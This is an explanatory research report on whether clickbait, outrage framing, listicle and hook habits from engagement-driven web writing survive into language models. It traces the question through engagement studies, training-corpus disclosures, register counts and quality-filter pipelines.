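# Whether the rhetorical habits of engagement-driven platforms survive in language models

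## What the question asks and what would count as survival

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text one small piece at a time from an enormous collection of existing text, most of it from the web. Much of the web was written to win clicks, shares and replies, because these earned a site or an account money or standing. This report covers four recognisable habits of such writing, together called platform habits: hooks, outrage framing, listicle structure and clickbait cadence. When one of them appears in a chatbot's answer, the model may have picked it up from the web, but that explanation combines several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

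### The four habits and how to count them

A hook is an opening or closing line that withholds something so that the reader continues. In the invented example "She opened the fridge and finally understood her electricity bill", the reader learns neither who she is nor what she saw. Linguists call this device forward reference, because a word points to something that the text specifies only later. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) list the words that usually create it: demonstratives such as "this", pronouns with no antecedent, and wh-words, as in "here's why". They open a curiosity gap, which the reader of a headline can close only by clicking. These words are easy to count in headlines, but in running prose "this" and "she" mostly point backwards, so a sensible count covers only first and last sentences. A closing hook may also be an offer,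 such as "There is one setting most people get wrong. Shall I tell you which?" Teaser endings in ChatGPT take this form.

Outrage framing presents a matter as a moral offence by an identifiable person or group, as in "The council sold your children's playground, and the developers are laughing at you." Researchers can count words of anger and blame, moral vocabulary, and sentences whose subject is a named culprit. Word lists can identify the vocabulary but can't distinguish an outraged post from a sober report of a trial, so researchers often ask readers instead. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users how angry each tweet's author was and whether the author showed hostility to the other political side. They put the same questions to the language model GPT-4 and got qualitatively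 the same results.

A listicle is an article written as a numbered or bulleted list of short items, usually announced in its title, such as "11 Things Your Dentist Notices Before You Sit Down". This habit is the easiest to count, using numerals in titles, list markers, words per item, and the share of the text inside lists. These measures also make it the easiest to overcount, because they pick up recipes and installation guides, where numbered steps are useful.

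Clickbait cadence means short emphatic sentences, exaggeration and staged contrasts, as in this example: "This is not a saucepan. It is a revolution. Your kitchen will never recover." One can count sentence length, superlatives and intensifiers, stacked punctuation, and denials followed immediately by an assertion. Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues (2022), in *Click me…!*, counted some of these features in Facebook posts by checking for marks such as "!!!" and for 119 stock phrases. Such counts can produce false positives. Theirs scored a Guardian headline about the best Cyber Monday deals as clickbait because "best" is on the list.

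### Whether the habits win engagement

A platform that sells advertising has a reason to show people whatever keeps them there, and many platforms rank posts with an algorithm that predicts how a user will react to each one. As of April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. To find out what such ranking selects, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then shuffled the two sets together and had the user rate them.

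The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The users' choice of accounts cannot explain the gap, because the comparison tweets came from accounts they had chosen. The design may even understate the long-run effect, because ranking also influences whom people follow and what authors learn to post. This is fairly direct evidence that engagement ranking favours something close to outrage framing, but it is not evidence about the other three habits.

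The best evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, an American site that helped to invent clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015 it tested rival headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random and counting clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 12,448 of 22,743 such experiments that met its criteria. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so a negative word added about three clicks per ten thousand showings.

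The same data give mixed evidence on whether outrage draws clicks. Angry words had no clear effect, and moral words were associated with fewer clicks. However, an exploratory analysis of blended emotions did associate outrage with more clicks. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, so anger may matter more for sharing. That would fit the Twitter result, where the ranking rewarded replies and reposts.

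Hooks do somewhat better. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that the winner more often contained "I" or a third-person pronoun such as "she", a typical form of forward reference. "You" made no reliable difference. All their features together predicted the winning headline only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, which also analyzes Upworthy's experiments, reports that wording affects clicks but that earlier research and industry advice don't reliably predict whether a given feature raises or lowers them. These three analyses all use one website's archive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across independent sites would be. Upworthy's later stories also drew fewer clicks than its early ones, which suggests that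 the style worked best while it was new.

There is little evidence on listicles. Neither Robertson's team nor Gligorić's measured list format. In one experiment in the archive, the headline "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" drew 0.83%, while a rival headline that withheld nearly everything drew 1.10%, but a single test is weak evidence.

Evidence on whether clickbait style increases engagement is mixed. *Reading dies in complexity*, which draws on 7,371 headline experiments at the Washington Post in 2021 and 2022, reports that online news readers prefer simple writing, but simple writing need not be emphatic. Jung and colleagues looked at emphasis more directly, in 4,410 posts by ten news organisations during one week of 2017. Stacked punctuation was associated with about 73% more reactions when it appeared in the headline, but 19% fewer when it appeared in the text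 above the link. Stock clickbait phrases in the headline were associated with 23% fewer reactions. The posts were not randomised, so differences between the stories may explain part of these results.

An experiment from November 2026 counts against the idea that these habits win engagement at all. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar reports on 203 adults who rated mock social media posts, some in clickbait style and some plain, some true and some false. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely to do so with the clickbait versions. They also found the clickbait versions less credible, and clickbait reduced trust more when the content was true. The drop in willingness to engage was concentrated among people who knew more about how news media work.

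Upworthy counted what people did, whereas the 203 adults predicted what they would do in response to made-up posts, probably somewhat aware that liking clickbait is nothing to be proud of. Milli and colleagues found a similar split on Twitter. Users rated the political tweets in the ranked timeline 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking makes people stay longer. So a rhetorical habit can increase engagement even when people disapprove of it. This matters for language models because part of their training relies on people's judgements of answers, and a considered judgement is closer to a survey response than to a click.

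### From web text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers assemble a corpus, typically trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, and filter the documents for quality using rules or classifiers. They then train the model on a single task, predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody labels a passage as a hook or a listicle, but any regularity that helps prediction can affect those numbers, and style helps prediction a great deal.

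This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. It will most likely produce seven numbered reasons if given the title "7 Reasons Your Bread Won't Rise", and it will continue in the style of a judge if given the opening of a court judgment. It has no settled way of answering a question, so a claim about how often it uses hooks only makes sense alongside the prompts used to test it.

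Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers continue training it to predict the next word, but now on examples that pair a request with a good response. Human contractors write some of the responses, and other models write many of the rest. If those responses use bullet points and end with a cheerful offer of more help, the model learns to answer that way.

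In preference tuning, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the best one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Approval from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, can serve the same purpose. This stage can strengthen features that nobody meant to reward. For example, if raters slightly prefer answers with headings, many rounds of training can make headings a fixed habit of the model. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. All training after the base model is called post-training, and it produces a tuned model.

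### Three senses of survival

Ability is the weakest sense in which a platform habit can survive. It means only that the model can write this way when asked. A prompt is enough to test it, such as a request for a clickbait headline about a tax form. Today's assistants do this easily, so we learn little when a model passes. A failure would be more interesting, since it might mean that filtering had removed the material or that post-training had suppressed it.

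A model uses a habit by default when it does so unasked. Testing for this requires prompts that do not invite the habit, a count of how often it appears, and a human baseline, which is how often people use the same feature in the same register. A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, advertising or instructions. The choice of register can determine the result. Nickl and colleagues compared news headlines with Upworthy's headlines and with the titles of some 2.3 million scientific preprints. Pronouns and wh-words are characteristic of Upworthy's headlines and virtually absent from the preprint titles. A model that put a pronoun in every fifth title would seem very chatty compared with the preprints and might seem restrained compared with Upworthy.

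The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Across about 40 million news headlines from two decades, Nickl and colleagues found that headlines grew longer and more negative and that pronouns and wh-words became more common. In 2000, roughly half of the New York Times's headlines were bare noun phrases, a format that has since declined. The data are observational and cannot show that the pursuit of clicks caused these changes. Even so, a model will look more like clickbait when compared with headlines from 2005 than with recent ones. Because the trends differed little between outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality, a filter that removed only disreputable sites would probably leave much of the style in the corpus.

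An assistant's answers are also hard to compare with human writing because no human register matches them exactly. Advice columns, forum replies and reference works each resemble them in some respects, so a careful comparison would try more than one. The comparison also needs to match texts by length, since a longer text has more room for any feature.

Inheritance is the causal claim that a model has the habit because of its pretraining text. Testing it requires changing the training data while holding everything else fixed. For example, researchers could pretrain two models of the same design and size on equal amounts of text, with listicles removed from one corpus, and then give both identical post-training. The replacement text should cover the same subjects, or the experiment will remove cooking and travel along with the format. If the habit is rarer in the model trained without listicles,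 the listicles were part of the cause. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of a leading commercial model, so researchers mostly work with small models or train an existing model further on platform text. Further training can show that such text can produce a habit, but not whether it did so in a particular assistant.

A high rate of a habit in a tuned model doesn't establish that the model inherited it from platform text, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose people who write kitchen advice use a bulleted list in 15 answers out of 100, and a tuned model does so in 70. The model clearly uses lists by default, and it could have picked up the habit from listicles in its corpus. But suppose also that the base model, given the same questions laid out as a forum page, used a list in only 12 answers out of 100, and that raters in preference tuning regularly chose the bulleted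 version of two otherwise equal answers. The rise from 12 to 70 then came after pretraining. Developers could retrain the model without a single listicle, keep the same raters, and still end up near 70, because the model would have learned how to make lists from recipes and manuals.

The raters have been reading the web for years, and they may like lists partly because listicles accustomed them to the form. That would be an influence of platforms on language models, but it would come through the raters' taste, so changing the pretraining corpus would not remove it. A low rate in a tuned model does not rule out inheritance either. A model that never volunteers an outraged headline may have learned the habit in pretraining and lost it in post-training, so the base model should be tested too.

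## How much persuasive, opinionated and social media text is in training corpora

A model can inherit platform habits only from text in its pretraining corpus, so it matters how much of that text was written to win attention. Some developers use posts from a social platform that they own or pay to access. Developers also collect pages from the open web, where many publishers write in the same style to attract visitors from search engines and social media. Any crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) can pick up an Upworthy article, for example. Opting out of training on X (formerly Twitter) can keep a user's posts from one developer, but any developer can still collect articles written to be shared there.

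### Posts from X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit

Much of the public information about social media posts in training data comes from documents that European law requires. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content using an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template includes a list of the top 10% of scraped domains. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

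Disclosures about training on X posts have changed the most. In July 2024 the technology site Thurrott quoted X's support page for Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as stating that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data (including public X posts)". X was by then using public posts for training and fine-tuning, which prompted an inquiry by the Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC). FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) confirmed that users could object. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts" among the pretraining text without naming a platform. Five weeks later the company, by then renamed, issued a second version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which changed the phrase to "X social media posts". The listed posts exclude those of users who have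 opted out.

Meta has named its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, for longer. Its *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) described the material as public posts, comments, and photos with their captions, shared by adults. Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reported the start of this training in Europe and said private WhatsApp conversations were exempt. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Muse Spark, again lists publicly shared posts from both platforms.

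Meta also explains why it uses posts on a web page about its training data. It says that public and licensed data provide "breadth and quality", while content from its own products helps the models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. If Meta means this literally, it wants its models to learn, among other things, how people write on Facebook.

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, sells access to its posts. DW's *Reddit, OpenAI strike deal to use forums to feed ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the company made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, a few months after one that let Google's parent company train AI models on Reddit data. OpenAI described its deal as access to Reddit's Data API, a live feed of posts, which would help ChatGPT's users find Reddit content. A chatbot can look up posts without being trained on them, so the deal alone doesn't show that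 OpenAI's models learned from Reddit. Reddit also sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), Reddit's shares fell 21% after an earnings report that announced no new AI licensing deals.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not mention Reddit in the summaries they filed for three of their main models:

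- In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and otherwise refers to types of site, including "community and general-interest sites".
- In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, the company also names Common Crawl. Its list of crawled sites runs to technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document sharing and mathematics.
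- In Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, the company describes websites from the educational, government, legal and research sectors. It mentions commercially licensed data in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* but doesn't name the licensors there.

Google's descriptions of Gemini's training data are broad, so a platform's absence from them is weak evidence that its posts are absent from the corpus. Read alone, Google's summary could give the impression that Gemini learned to write from textbooks and court rulings. The corpus probably contains Reddit posts, given the licence, but Google has not confirmed this in either document.

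None of these developers gives an amount either. The template has three size brackets for text, and Meta, SpacexAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all chose the top one, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). That bracket has no upper limit, so the share of posts would be unknown even if a developer revealed how many it used. A trillion tokens of posts would be 10% of a 10-trillion-token corpus but 2.5% of a 40-trillion-token one. Developers can evidently disclose more. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of grades, gives the small developer Pleias grades of A or A+ for transparency, and the language models of the five companies above C or C+.

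The developer's choice of posts also matters. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, so a corpus of popular posts would probably contain a larger share of angry posts than one of all public posts. Meta and SpacexAI describe their selection only in general terms, such as removing low-quality content, so outsiders can't tell which kind of corpus they have built.

### Counting advertising, opinion and news on the open web

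Researchers can say much more about the open web, because some large corpora are public. One is HPLT v2, which Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. They extracted its 21 billion documents, in 193 languages, from 4.5 petabytes of pages saved by Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Most of the crawls date from 2012 to 2022, a period that includes the years when Upworthy was most popular and mostly precedes ChatGPT. The team set its extraction software to leave out reader comments, so the corpus is largely missing the arguments below articles.

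*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses this collection to study registers. It relies on a classifier that Henriksson and others had built earlier by training an existing language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on web pages that people had labelled by register. The classifier scores each new page for every register, and the page receives every label with a score of at least 0.4. There are nine main registers and 25 narrower ones, such as news, which belongs to narrative.

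The classifier's F1 score, which falls when it misses a correct label or adds a wrong one, averages 77% on the five languages it was trained on. That is good enough for a rough picture of a corpus, but small differences between registers could be due to its errors.

The table gives two measures of the English data. Myntti and colleagues counted tokens in a version from which the HPLT team had removed only near-duplicates. Burchell and colleagues calculated what percentage of the data had each label and no other main label.

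| Main register | Typical texts | Tokens, in billions | Only this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 10.8% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 5.4% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 6.5% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 3.3% |
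| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 1.8% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 0.2% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 0.5% |
| More than one label | | | 23.6% |
| No label | | | 2.5% |

Advertising and commercial pages, opinion, and news each supply about 400 billion tokens of English, with news at 404 billion. Each is roughly four times as large as recipes and instructions.

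These figures can't be turned into shares by adding up the token column, because the labels overlap. Suppose a page called "9 Mattresses That Will Save Your Back" reviews mattresses and earns a commission on each sale. If the classifier gives it 0.7 for persuasion and 0.5 for opinion, a simple count of every page with each label would include its text in both totals. A narrower register can also have a larger published total than the broader one it belongs to. The register for descriptions of a thing or person has 781 billion tokens, while the informational register it belongs to has 695 billion.

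Text labelled only as commercial makes up 10.8% of the data. If every page with several labels were also partly commercial, the figure would rise to 34.4%. The same calculation for opinion gives a range of 5.4% to 29.0%. Classification errors make these limits approximate, and the true values probably lie well inside them, but persuasive and opinionated writing clearly makes up a substantial part of this corpus. A commercial developer's corpus may differ considerably, since it will have gone through other filters and may include books, code and synthetic text.

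### What each register does for a model's scores

Developers choose training text partly by testing how it affects a model's abilities, so a register that raises test scores is more likely to be kept. Myntti and colleagues tested registers this way by training a series of small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on up to 100 billion tokens. They trained one model only on commercial text, another only on opinion, another only on news, and so on. For comparison, they also trained a model on a random sample of the whole HPLT collection and included one trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. All the models had the same design and size.

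They then tested every model on nine standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of school science, everyday physical and social reasoning, sentence completion and general knowledge. The model trained on a random sample beat every model trained on a single register. Of the single-register models, those trained on descriptions and how-to instructions did best. Those trained on commercial text, lyrics and machine translation were near the bottom, and all three scored below random guessing on the harder of two science tests.

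The model trained on news also performed poorly, which surprised the researchers because news has a reputation as good training data. It did far worse than the model trained on narrative text, the broader register that includes news. The researchers were also surprised that the model trained on opinion ranked fourth, ahead of those trained on narrative and informational text. It did especially well on everyday reasoning.

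In a second experiment, the team mixed registers, starting with equal parts of how-to instructions, descriptions, and pages that were both instructive and informational. Adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised the average score markedly, above that of the FineWeb model. Adding narrative text lowered it slightly, and adding forum discussions and then speech lowered it more.

Some of the benefit of adding opinion text could come from variety, because adding a register also shrinks the share of the others. The experiment used only one model per mixture, so it can't show how much scores vary by chance. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, opinion text brought a large gain that mostly disappeared once narrative text joined the mixture. Such a fragile effect may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. Still, opinion text helped both alone and in a mixture, and nothing in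 the results suggests that a developer would gain by removing it.

Results like these give developers a reason to cut advertising and news and to keep reviews and opinion blogs. That could make headlines written for clicks rarer while leaving in opinion writing, which lends itself to outrage framing. But this extrapolates from the experiment, which trained a model on advertisements alone, as no developer would. None of the mixtures included commercial text as a separate component, so it remains unclear whether a modest amount of advertising harms a model at all.

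The study also did not measure style. A multiple-choice benchmark checks which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without requiring it to write prose. If the opinion model wrote indignantly or the commercial model ended every paragraph with a teaser, their scores would not show it. Researchers could test inheritance fairly directly by giving the existing models the same neutral openings and counting the rhetorical habits in what they write, although the registers differ in subject matter as well as style.

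### Habits that nobody has counted in a corpus

Register is a poor measure of how common these habits are. The opinion register contains sermons and restaurant reviews as well as angry columns. A hook can open a news story, an advertisement or a recipe, and a numbered list of tips might count as instructions, opinion or persuasion depending on what it recommends. Only listicles have a usable count, because they are a separate format in WebOrganizer, another scheme for sorting web pages. No published study appears to have measured how common hooks, outrage framing and clickbait cadence are in a pretraining corpus.

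Researchers have labelled plenty of clickbait, but in small collections meant for training detectors. *ClickGuard* (2026), a project to build a browser extension that detects clickbait, uses two datasets totalling about 53,000 headlines and a third set with 38,830 social media posts. HPLT v2 has more than 200,000 times as many documents as these three sets have items. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) also labels the tactic each headline uses, and its survey of earlier work covers collections in Bangla, Romanian, Turkish and Chinese. For outrage, the closest recent work is *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a large study of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) on Japanese X. All of these datasets consist of headlines or posts, and nobody would pretrain a large model on any of them.

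Definitions of clickbait differ between projects, but people who share one can evidently apply it consistently, so the gap isn't due to any great difficulty in recognising clickbait. For *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025; Spanish for "I saved you a click"), three people labelled each of a set of news tweets. After discussing their disagreements on a first hundred, they reached an agreement score of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

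The obvious next step would be to run a clickbait detector over a whole corpus, as the HPLT team did with registers, and correct the estimate using a random sample of pages labelled by hand. This would take weeks of work but no new methods. The correction is needed because these detectors are trained on headlines, while web pages are mostly body text, and because a detector that does well on a balanced test can badly overestimate something rare. ClickGuard used equal numbers of clickbait and ordinary headlines, which is sensible for training but very unlike the web. Suppose that 20 pages in 1,000 are clickbait, and that a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It will flag 67 pages in total, more than three times the true number.

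Some developers may already have part of the answer. Meta says that any labels it attaches to its training data might show sentiment, topic or safety. Sentiment labels would let it estimate how much of the Facebook text in its corpus is hostile, although it would still need to separate angry posts about a named culprit from sad or frightened ones. Meta's account of the data gives no such figures.

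## Which listicles, advertisements and forum posts quality filters keep

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Simple rules and the removal of duplicates left 200 billion tokens, and a trained classifier then picked about 30 billion of those, less than 2% of the original. The counts of advertising and opinion in HPLT v2 come from text that had gone through very little of this filtering, so a rhetorical habit that is common there could still be rare in the text a model learns from.

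### Rules on symbols, bullets and repetition

Some text is lost before any filtering rule applies, when software extracts the words from a page's code. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of extracted text and shows the results for two pages. For a New York Times article from 1990, the least selective version includes the headline, "A Guide To Markets", along with many menu items. The two cleaner versions, which produced better models, omit the headline. They also omit the title of the second page, a question about dashes. Two pages are a tiny sample, but if these tools regularly drop titles, a corpus may contain many clickbait articles without the headlines that made people click.

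Many developers then apply rules written for MassiveText, a corpus that DeepMind built in 2021. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists them. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words and fewer than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. It must also have fewer than 90% of its lines starting with a bullet point and fewer than 30% ending with an ellipsis. The minimum length removes pages that hold one short post, and the limit on hash signs removes pages full of hashtags. The limit on lines ending with an ellipsis removes index pages full of cut-off teasers, but it keeps an article whose only such line is a cliffhanger at the end.

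The bullet rule catches few listicles. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, has a stricter limit of 70%, but it counts only lines that start with a round bullet or a hyphen, so numbered items don't count. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) adds two rules that come closer to catching listicles. They remove a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation. Suppose the article about what your dentist notices has 11 short numbered headings, each followed by two paragraphs. A third of its lines are short and two thirds end with a full stop, so it passes. The rules would remove a bare list of forty product names, as they do catalogues and menus, but a typical listicle contains too much prose to be removed.

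An older rule, from Google's C4 corpus, would have had a larger effect. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) describes it as deleting every line that doesn't end with a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. Applied to the dentist article, it would delete all 11 headings and leave the 22 paragraphs, removing the list format but none of the sentences. It would also delete most headlines, but would keep "You won't believe number 7!" because of the exclamation mark. The FineWeb team left out this rule, which would have removed about 30% of the tokens, compared with about 10% for their own punctuation rule.

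Other rules delete signs of engagement from a page but keep the post itself in the corpus. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes deleting lines that are mostly capitals, counters such as "3 likes", and short "Read more..." prompts. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) also deletes counts of shares, retweets, upvotes and followers.

Both pipelines also discard a whole page if the flagged lines make up more than 5% of its words. In a thread of 40 comments, each 20 words long and followed by a line such as "12 likes", the counters account for 80 of 880 words, or 9%, so the whole thread is discarded. If the comments averaged 60 words, the counters would account for about 3%, and the thread would be kept. The rule therefore favours threads of long comments, whether or not the comments are angry.

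Rules on repetition mainly catch spam. *DeGenTWeb* lists limits that remove a page if a single two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters, as might happen when a site repeats "cheap flights" to rank higher in search results. None of the rules described here counts exclamation marks, superlatives or words of blame. Text that has the rhythm of clickbait or is framed to provoke outrage uses ordinary words in complete sentences, so it mostly passes, though many developers filter out toxic text separately.

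Developers don't always apply these rules to every page. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-CC* that a standard set of them, together with a filter for improbable wording, removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier had rated as high quality. They stopped using the rules on their best-rated pages, and their test models did slightly better. In a pipeline like theirs, whether a listicle is kept depends mostly on the classifier.

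### Removing duplicates

Websites copy popular articles, and deduplication removes many of the copies. The software looks for documents that share most of their short word sequences and keeps one of them. If 200 sites republish the same list of dental secrets, the corpus might end up with a single version, so this step partly cancels the extra weight an article gains from being copied. Deduplication doesn't remove articles that share only a formula, such as a thousand articles that each promise "one weird trick" for a different problem, because most of their text differs.

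Deduplication also leaves many copies in place, so text that stays online or gets copied can still count several times. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the FineWeb team removed near-duplicates only within each crawl of the web, so an article that stayed online for years could enter the corpus once per crawl. The team chose this method because, when it deduplicated across all the crawls, the pages left from a 2013 crawl more often had very few punctuated lines, a sign of poor text. Su and colleagues estimate that near-duplicates make up around 80% of both FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, and the corpus that Li and colleagues built.

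### Listicles before and after two classifiers

The last step is usually a trained classifier that scores each page for quality. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to find out what such classifiers select. It assigns every page one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They drafted the categories from existing web directories, used the language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing the results. One revision merged comment sections with discussion forums because models did not reliably distinguish the two.

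Running such a large model on a whole corpus would have been extremely expensive, so the researchers trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. They trained it first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one. Where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 92% of the time. The researchers then used the classifier to label the 200 billion tokens left after rule-based filtering and deduplication.

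WebOrganizer's Listicle format covers articles presented as lists, including "Buzzfeed-style articles" and top-ten lists. Spam/Ads covers pages that consist mainly of spam, stuffed keywords or short advertisements, while pages that describe and promote a product have a separate format. Each page gets only one format, so a numbered list of mattresses that earns a commission counts as either a listicle or an advertisement.

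Wettig and colleagues then compared two widely used classifiers on this corpus. FineWeb-Edu scores educational value. Its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade sample pages, then trained a small model to predict the grades. DCLM-fasttext, by Li and colleagues, scores how closely a page's words and word pairs resemble a reference set. Wettig and colleagues describe that set as mostly GPT-4 conversations, but Li and colleagues report that half of its 200,000 examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic requests and answers, and half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

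Each classifier selected its top-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the 200 billion. The table shows each format's share of the text before and after filtering. The last two columns are pass rates, which equal 15% times the share after, divided by the share before.

| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext | FineWeb-Edu pass rate | DCLM-fasttext pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
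| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% | 4% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 14% | 15% |
| Spam/Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3% | 10% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Q&A forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 49% |

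Neither filter changed the share of listicles much. Listicles made up 6.2 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 3.1%. DCLM-fasttext kept about 0.93 billion of those, or 15%, matching the overall pass rate, so their share stayed the same. FineWeb-Edu lowered it to 2.8%, a difference small enough that labelling errors could explain it.

The DCLM-fasttext filter cut comment sections from 16.6 billion tokens to 3.7 billion, but their share of the data rose from 8.3% to 12.4% because the filter removed a larger proportion of everything else. The share matters more here than the token count because developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on.

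Both classifiers remove most advertising. Product pages fall from 11.5% to 4.1% or less, and Spam/Ads also shrinks, though DCLM-fasttext lets through nearly three times as much as FineWeb-Edu. The two differ most on forum text. FineWeb-Edu roughly halves the share of comment sections, the format that includes Reddit, whereas DCLM-fasttext increases it by half. DCLM-fasttext also raises the share of text about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%. More comments and more politics could mean more outrage framing, but the labels don't measure tone.

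Even if a filter leaves the share of listicles unchanged, it might keep the calm ones and drop those with the most breathless titles. Wettig and colleagues have some evidence on selection within categories. They trained models on random pages mixed in the same proportions of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This recovered 84% of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext. So DCLM-fasttext's benefit depends heavily on which pages it picks within a category, but nobody has checked whether the listicles it picks have fewer hooks.

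*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most raise DCLM-fasttext's score, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "Edit:" and "ELI5", the name of a Reddit forum. Reddit users write "Edit:" to mark a later change to a post, and "Additionally" is common in chatbot output. "Why" could begin a child's question about the sky or a headline such as "Why Dentists Never Buy This Toothpaste". A classifier that uses only single words and word pairs has little ability to distinguish the two.

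If a filter chose human web text for a base model partly because it resembled an earlier chatbot's answers, that chatbot's habits influenced which human writing the model learned from. So if the model often answers in neat lists, this may not reflect the influence of human web text alone, even though the model has had no post-training.

Developers can also change these proportions by choosing how much of each format to train on. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks, one testing exam questions and the other common sense. The predicted mixture nearly doubled the share of listicles, to 5.7%, and cut Spam/Ads to almost nothing. Oddly, the best mixtures for each benchmark alone had a smaller share of listicles than the corpus, and the researchers warn that such predictions are sensitive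 to noise. This is weak evidence that listicles help, but it suggests that a developer trying to raise benchmark scores would have no clear reason to remove them.

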